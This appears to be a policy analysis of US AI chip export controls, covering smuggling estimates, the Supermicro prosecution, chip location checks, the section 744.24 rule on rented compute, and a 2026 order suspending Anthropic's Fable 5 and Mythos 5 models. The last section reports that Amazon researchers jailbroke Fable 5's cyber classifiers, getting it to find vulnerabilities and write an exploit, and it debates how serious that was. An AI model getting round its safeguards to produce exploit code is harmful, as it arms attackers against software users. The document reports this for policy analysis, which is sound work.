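An earlier paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. These would have provided about a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure to project the volume for 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them, in H100 equivalents (H100e).

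| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals, because medians of skewed distributions generally don't. Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their assumptions about which kinds of chip were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch estimates about 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk but over 50 per cent more H100 equivalents, because it thinks about half of the smuggled chips came from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

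The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS method would affect all three.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips, a tiny fraction of the model-based estimates.

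C4ADS counted only chips the documents mention explicitly, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. Its work is better evidence of who received chips than of how many were received. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, which made them the kind of users BIS was targeting in 2022.

Customs data give a result much closer to the models' estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips. But if the missing $3 billion were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 170,000 H100e through one country.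 That would make the lowest estimates of the total look unlikely, and the comparison does not depend on what sellers told reporters.

### How much depends on the detection rate

The most important number in Epoch's diversion model is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. A simple calculation illustrates how much the model's estimate depends on this share, although the model itself draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity.

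Public allegations of smuggling cover 282,000 H100e. If half of that reached China, and those 141,000 H100e were 80 per cent of everything smuggled, the total would be about 176,000 H100e. If they were 25 per cent, it would be 564,000, and if they were 10 per cent, 1.4 million. The estimate varies by a factor of eight depending on the share assumed.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, where investigators find about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they find about a third. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can usually trace the earlier sales. These comparisons are reasonable, but they are still analogies. Epoch gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. At 60 per cent, the illustration's total would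 be 235,000.

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power allegedly smuggled into China, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). They are Supermicro, with about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres, according to Bloomberg, held far fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would reduce the alleged total by about two fifths. One more indictment on the scale of the Supermicro case could raise the total by half.

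### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The announcement does not name the company, which is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro).

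Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the servers went to China. The indictment gives no total for the amount that reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million of servers went there in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price in the case, $510 million would buy nearly 29,000 H100e. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's auditors and then a Commerce Department inspector.

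Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant and says it has cut ties with all three men.

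Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, treats the Supermicro case as proof that smugglers have systematically evaded the controls. She also cites an unrelated prosecution from the same month, over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The US attorney in the Supermicro case said his office had disrupted the scheme. Both descriptions fit, because the scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its rule, and prosecutors did not bring charges until almost two and a half years later. Convictions may deter other brokers, but they will not bring back the servers.

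Evidence from CNAS suggests that the government did not try hard to enforce the controls in the early years. BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even after the agency took on the chip controls. Smugglers probably earned $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year for enforcement. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise the whole agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

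*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of any fines their information leads to. The bill still needed the House's approval. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. The estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they do not yet show the effect of these measures.

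### Checking where a chip is

A warehouse inspection shows where the servers are only on the day of the visit, and only if the servers are genuine. Some American lawmakers want the chips themselves to provide their location at any time. The best-known method, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, uses a feature of modern GPUs that lets a chip prove its identity cryptographically. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

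The delay before a chip replies to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the message and reply travelled at most 1,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, so a late reply is a reason to investigate but not proof that anyone has moved the chip. An owner can refuse to answer, which is suspicious but does not reveal where the chip is.

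Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require similar checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, shortly after the Supermicro indictment. The bill would also make chipmakers report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

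By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose agreement the sponsors needed had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version in the defence bill would have the Commerce Department require a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than location tracking, depending on how the department writes the rule.

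Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the senator's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its own software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. Under heavy government pressure, the company had found that it could do more than it had claimed. The software covers only some of Nvidia's customers, though, and presumably will not track the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

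### Chips that never arrived

Smuggled chips are the visible part of an export control's effect. The chips that Chinese companies would have bought without the control leave no record, so there is no good way to count them.

If the 660,000 H100e smuggled into China was 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, the world had about 22 million H100e and China, with three times the smuggled amount, had about 2 million. In proportion to its economy, China would have had about 3.7 million. Legal purchases and domestic production gave it only about 1.3 million, a shortfall of 2.4 million. On these figures, smuggling filled a little over a quarter of the shortfall, with a range from an eighth to two thirds across Epoch's interval. The benchmark is crude, so these fractions are only rough estimates.

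Prices give mixed evidence about how scarce the chips are in China. Epoch reports that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which means they were hard to get. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents might mean that smuggled chips were plentiful, or that few Chinese customers wanted to rent them. Prices for the same chip over several years would be more useful than either observation.

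US licensing records also suggest large unmet demand in China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in two years. Approved buyers may not purchase all of these chips, but companies that could easily get chips illegally would have had less reason to apply.

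### China's compute against America's

The second measure is how much compute each country ends up with. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is close to the 9 per cent that the smuggling estimate implies, which gives slightly more confidence in both figures because they rely on different data.

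Smuggling has to keep growing to hold its share of the market, because the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, so smuggling may have grown slightly faster than legal sales, but the uncertainty intervals are too wide to be sure. Chinese factories have not made up the difference, since Huawei's output in 2026 will probably be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

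The controls do not explain the whole gap. American companies would have bought more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they have more money to spend on them. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Some of that difference may be a result of the controls, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers. Kozlowskyj cites an estimate that, without chip exports to China, the American advantage in compute would be between 21 and 49 times, but does not explain how it was calculated. The wide range suggests that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

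The controls do better on this measure than on any other. If they made no difference, it would be hard to explain the price premium, the licence applications and a seven-to-one ratio together.

### How far Chinese models trail

Officials care about chips mainly because of what people do with them, so the third measure is the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI tracks this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it calculates how much earlier the best American model had the same score as that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and every leading model was American. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

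More recent data cover open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. Open-weight models can come from any country, so this does not directly measure China's lag, but it gives no sign that the lag is growing. The index also cannot be used to judge what the controls changed, because its data begin in January 2023, three months after the first rule, and so do not show how far behind Chinese developers were before.

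The gap looks smaller still in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A four-month lead sounds much more significant than a 2.7 per cent lead, but both figures can describe the same pair of models.

One might expect a developer with a seventh of the compute to trail by more than a few months. One possible explanation is that, as hyperglobalists argue, better methods spread quickly and make up for missing chips. Another is that a country's total compute matters less than how much its best company can gather in one place. A few developers with a large share of China's chips could train strong models while everyone else goes without. The totals also leave out compute that Chinese developers rent abroad.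 Test scores do not measure how many people a company can serve, where a shortage of chips might hurt more.

Chinese developers still seem to need American chips. CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. If so, Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of leaks in the controls, and the gap might widen if officials closed them.

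### Failure, success and what would decide

Smugglers obtained 660,000 H100e, which is a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's. People can cite the first share as evidence that the controls have failed, or the second as evidence that they have worked. The value of the seven-month lag depends on what officials want the controls to achieve. It is short if they want to prevent China from ever having some dangerous capability, but useful if they want their own cyber defenders to get it first.

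The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Beyond Chips* that policymakers should expect chip controls to slow China, not stop it. The article cites the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those controls delayed the bloc's access to technology but did not ultimately prevent it. If the aim is to slow China, the evidence on compute favours the controls, while the evidence on models is consistent with a modest delay that may have other causes.

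The standard in BIS's 2022 rule is harder to meet. The rule was concerned with weapons and military modernisation, and a military laboratory does not need a tenth of the world's compute. A few dozen chips may be enough for some of its work, and C4ADS found such institutions buying about that many. The controls have probably failed to keep chips from the Chinese military but at least partly limited what the country's AI companies can build.

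Better evidence could settle several of these points, and a random sample of chips would be the most useful. If officials picked 2,000 restricted chips at random from sales records in Southeast Asia and could not account for 100, they could estimate that about 5 per cent had gone missing, with a calculable margin of error. That would replace the guess about detection rates, which now accounts for most of the uncertainty. CNAS similarly argues that location checks would produce data on the scale of smuggling as well as help to catch smugglers.

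The smuggling estimates for 2026 will also matter, because investigators disrupted several large operations that year. If smuggling fell and stayed low while demand for chips kept rising, the sceptics would have good evidence that the earlier leaks came from weak enforcement. If new companies replaced Megaspeed and the broker network within a few months, the hyperglobalists would have the stronger case. Chinese developers' lag will take longer to interpret. If compute matters as much as American officials assume, a seven-to-one disadvantage should leave Chinese developers further behind as training runs grow. If they are still only a few months behind in 2028 and the compute gap has not closed, the controls will have restricted chips without achieving what American officials wanted.

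## Whether controls can reach chips rented from abroad

A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one into China. The United States had no settled rule against this until November 2026, and the current rule relies on companies in other countries to be honest and cooperate.

### Why renting was lawful

The controls of 2022 and 2023 required a licence to send an advanced chip to China and, from November 2023, to send one anywhere if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China. A developer from Shenzhen could not buy 5,000 H100s for its own data centre in Johor without a licence. A Malaysian company could buy them, since Malaysia was not a restricted destination, and rent them to the developer. BIS's advice that its rules did not cover rented computing capacity was nearly twenty years old by 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access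 Security Act*.

Chinese companies noticed early that they could rent restricted chips. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the Chinese voice-recognition company iFlyTek rented Nvidia A100s through third parties when it could not buy them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that in the following years Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but the article argues that a Chinese company had little reason to run that risk when it could apparently rent the same chips legally.

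The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. China had about 2 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025. If that stock did not grow, and if the estimates are shares of owned and rented chips together, China would be renting about 670,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and a million a year later. The first figure is about as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in 2024 and 2025. These forecasts are hard to check because rentals leave no customs record, but they suggest that a government that stopped all smuggling and ignored renting would block only about half of the compute China gets by these two routes.

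### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration responded with a rule to limit how many chips other countries could have. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025, in the administration's last week. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies in the first, China and other arms-embargoed countries in the third, and everyone else in the second.

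Second-tier countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, got quotas. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, and a government could double it by giving certain assurances to Washington. Small orders were exempt under a separate exception, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s.

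A quota reduces the number of chips available to rent but does not determine who rents them. A country with 50,000 GPUs could still have let a Chinese developer use 20,000 of them for a large training run, unless another provision prevented it. The rule's control on model weights was meant partly to prevent such runs.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that officials had written the rule without formal consultation and called it "poorly calibrated" (SIA (2025)). In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

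The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, for Chinese-owned buyers outside China, from one section of the regulations to another. Once BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). So for about a year some exporters were unsure whether a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy the chips without a licence, let alone rent them.

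### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, as it regulates shipments. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes the bill's progress to what many people saw as a gap in BIS's powers. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules under it.

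The American Action Forum, in *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation*, expects the bill to hamper foreign adversaries' military and AI work but also to limit innovation in the United States. American cloud companies sell worldwide, and checking each customer costs money and drives some away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls and describes the bill as covering chips hosted in the United States.

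In the same month, BIS tried a narrower measure. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of H200-class chips to China, made licences conditional on buyers screening their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such a condition is on firm legal ground because the applicant accepts it in return for the chips. But it binds only people who need a licence, and the Malaysian company in the example above did not.

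The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted on its own in November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to start again.

### Section 744.24

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, while the agency was still collecting comments. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and replaces its quotas with a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, under which the licence depends on who uses the chips after they arrive.

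A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that gives or will give a covered company access to more than 12 million TPP. A covered company has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which here mostly means China. The location of the company's staff doesn't matter, so the rule covers a Beijing firm's Singapore office but not a Canadian firm's Beijing office.

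Perkins Coie equates the old quota of 790 million TPP with 50,000 GPUs, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At that rate, the threshold is just under 760 H100s. The table applies this threshold to hypothetical arrangements, each for a single covered company, and leaves aside any licence that the destination country requires.

| H100s available to the covered company | TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
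| 500 at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 at each of two unconnected sites | 7.9 million at each | No |
| 700 at a site that holds 10,000 | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 at one site, used only to recommend products | 12.6 million | No, if the required report reaches BIS |

Linked sites are separate data centres networked to work as one. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data among the signs that sites are linked. Without the provision on linked sites, an operator could put 500 chips in each of two neighbouring data centres and rent out both.

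The provision should work better against training than against running finished models. A developer cannot train one model on 700 chips at each of ten unrelated companies as if they were a single cluster of 7,000. But it can run copies of a finished model at all ten and send each user's question to whichever company has spare capacity. It could serve many people that way without any one operator crossing the threshold. BIS might argue that the sites are linked because the customer balances its work across them, but none of the ten operators would be able to tell that it was doing so.

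The threshold also measures computing speed, regardless of how long the chips are used, so a developer can do a lot of computing below it by using fewer chips for longer. A company that uses 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that uses 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first does about 45 times as much computing. BIS presumably chose this measure because operators can check it before signing a contract.

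It is also unclear whether BIS counts several small customers separately or together. Its introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 chips at one site, none exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do, with 14.2 million TPP. An operator would want to know whether BIS combines them before accepting the third.

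The rule also applies to renting through an intermediary, because it covers access "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this includes a customer from elsewhere who trains models for such a company or provides models to one. Read literally, that last phrase could cover a French firm that rents 800 chips in Spain and sells a chatbot service to a Chinese bank, though BIS may not intend to go so far.

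### Chips already installed

Most of the chips that Chinese developers rent had left the factory before November 2026, so a rule about future shipments would have missed them. BIS covers them through the rules on transfers within a country. Under export law, a change in a chip's use or user can count as a transfer even if the chip doesn't move. A data centre that starts giving a covered company more than the threshold must get a licence, even if it bought the chips years ago for someone else.

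Data centres that were already doing so on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not "face future export restrictions". This threat concerns their next orders of chips, and BIS did not claim that it could switch off the chips they already have.

The suppliers also have duties that continue after delivery. They must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient must follow the agency's guidance on knowing its customers.

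### Five more countries, and the exceptions

The licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are separate from this worldwide test. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a client note on the legal directory's website, exports to some 40 countries already needed a licence. When BIS decides on applications, it will consider the quality of a country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement officers, which gives the five governments a reason to help. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

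Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this part if they report each month. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the parties and their parents, the type and number of chips, their TPP, and where and when they went. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so if Amazon rented 800 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese start-up, it would face the same licence requirement as a Singaporean operator.

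Most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and buyers on an approved list need no licence. The worldwide test still applies, so a Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia cannot legally rent replacements in Dubai.

The broadest exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. According to the note on Legal 500's website, it should help some social media and online shopping companies. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But recommendation and language models can run on the same chips, and the exception applies only if the computing is used exclusively for recommendation. A company that also used it to train a chatbot would lose the exception. Someone would have to check what the chips were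 doing to detect this, and many operators promise their customers not to.

### Was renting illegal all along?

BIS now maintains that much of this was never legal. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS says that the phrase always included cases in which such an entity bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

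Suppose a Johor data centre bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and a Chinese developer rented 6,000 of them. On BIS's reading, whoever supplied the chips for that purpose needed a licence at the time. If the developer rented only 4,000, the old rule did not apply, but the new one does, because 4,000 H100s supply about 63 million TPP, five times the new rule's threshold.

This can be reconciled with the agency's earlier advice if renting out computing power was free of control as a service, but shipping a chip abroad on behalf of a Chinese company was not. Few exporters seem to have understood the law that way, and the title of *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is a joke about a rule that turns out to have existed for three years. The claim that the rule is that old may still be useful to BIS, since an operator worried about its past conduct has a reason to cooperate now, though it also has a reason to keep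 quiet.

### What an operator has to find out

BIS has made a chain of companies responsible for enforcement. Nvidia or a server maker must obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers. The data centre must know who owns and controls those customers, directly or indirectly. If a customer resells computing power, the data centre must also know who buys from the reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns operators that knowing their customers may no longer be enough, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need.

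Controls are hardest to enforce when the customer lies. Suppose a new company in Singapore, with a local director and bank account, rents 800 H100s. Its money and engineers come from Shenzhen, and the engineers log in through a proxy in Singapore. The company register would not show this. A careful operator might notice that the customer has no website and paid a year in advance. The customer's working hours would be a weaker clue, because Singapore and China share a time zone. A careless operator would have little reason to check other than the rule itself.

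"Knowledge" in export law includes having reason to know, so a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. If the data centre's operator refuses to provide information, or cannot, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. This is the strongest part of the rule, because an operator that stays silent loses the shipment. False answers are harder to deal with, because the supplier can keep a file of signed statements and BIS would have to show that the supplier should have disbelieved them.

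Renting too many chips is also harder to detect than smuggling them. An inspector can find out that 500 chips are missing from a warehouse by counting the ones that remain, but when a covered company rents 500 chips too many, every chip is still in its rack. The location software that Nvidia announced and the checks in the Chip Security Act would correctly show that the chips were in Johor. The evidence is in the operator's invoices and user accounts, which BIS has no general right to read abroad. BIS can demand records from the supplier, ask the host government for help or wait for an informant.

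The monthly reports give BIS a count, which it did not have before, of what American companies send to the five countries. BIS could compare this count with the capacity those companies advertise, but the reports do not show who uses the chips. Cloud operators have records of who does, but a Malaysian operator, unlike SWIFT, may not keep a copy in the United States that officials could demand.

### What happens if an operator refuses

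An operator who loses access to Nvidia's chips will be renting out ageing equipment within a few years. BIS can also issue a temporary export prohibition or put an operator on its Entity List, which tends to frighten the operator's banks and suppliers as well. BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other companies four days after the rule took effect.

The threat matters most to operators that are still growing, which include all the large cloud companies. It matters much less to a firm set up to run a single data center that has all the chips it wants and a five-year contract with one Chinese customer. If BIS blacklists that firm, its owners can open the next data center under another name, as smugglers have done with shell companies. The rule's ownership checks make this harder, but they rely on the same kind of paperwork.

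BIS also threatens to penalise governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. These threats could persuade Malaysia or Thailand to act, since both sell a great deal to the United States. Their officials, unlike those of BIS, can enter a data centre and demand its accounts. But the penalties would fall on a whole economy for the conduct of one data centre, so Washington may hesitate to use them, and a host government that expects this will be slow to act.

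On the evidence so far, the rule probably can reach the large rentals that matter for training, because an operator with thousands of Nvidia chips in one place is easy to find and wants to buy more. It is less likely to reach smaller rentals through intermediaries, which is close to what the sceptics would expect. The rule does not keep a Chinese military laboratory from using 100 chips, but the threshold shows that BIS did not attempt that, since nobody needs a licence under section 744.24 for a rental of that size.

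Section 744.24 also does not cover chips in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The rule therefore does not forbid a Chinese company from renting chips there, though Washington would prefer this to the company renting in Johor because American officials can monitor it more easily. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap too, if it became law.

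### Reactions since November

BIS's announcement of the rule says it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS therefore has to investigate data centres abroad under a rule it did not write. If an operator challenges the rule in court, the operator's lawyers will quote BIS's old advice and its request to Congress for new powers.

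Companies have mostly reacted through their lawyers, who say the rule creates a great deal of work. Katten finds "good news" for data centres in allied countries because the rule does not ban American chips, but it warns both the data centres and the banks that finance them. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for one of the rule's two approved categories and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already cleared them. SIA complained that officials had not consulted the industry before issuing the Diffusion Rule, and that complaint may well return because this rule also took effect before anyone could formally comment on it.

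The lawyers are mainly unsure how BIS will handle licences. BIS will decide applications case by case, which suggests it is open to granting them, according to the note on Legal 500's website. But BIS has not published the factors it will weigh, or explained what happens to a data centre that applies within the 90 days and gets no answer. If BIS approved hundreds of applications, Chinese developers would keep roughly the computing power they rent today, but the US government would have a record of each of them.

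President Trump has talked about restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear what policy may follow. If he did restrict them, foreign operators would run more of the world's rented chips, and BIS has less power over those operators than over Amazon or Microsoft.

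## Whether governments can control access to AI models

BIS cannot switch off a chip in a Malaysian data centre, so its rule on rented compute relies on the operator wanting more chips later. Access to a hosted model is easier to control, because the provider can cut off one customer, or all of them, in minutes.

Nobody can control access to an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, very large by 2026 standards, takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. That fits on one hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about nine hours.

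### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the vulnerability. According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, federal officials reportedly heard about this from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

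At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. It had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers but left its older ones running. President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

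The government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Both sides agreed that Amazon had found one but disagreed about how much it mattered.

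*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the government's and Anthropic's versions of events. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's side. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon, and he accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

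Anthropic describes Fable as Mythos with more safeguards, and says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anyone who completely removed Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos. Officials who had just seen one method of getting around the safeguards work could reasonably worry about others.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known. It adds that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop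 nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests which found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, foreigners could still get elsewhere what the order denied them, at least for Amazon's examples.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion and ran the tests itself. The government published no tests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre did examine Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Outsiders could settle most of the dispute by repeating Amazon's prompts on several models.

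Some people suspected that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models. But it asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

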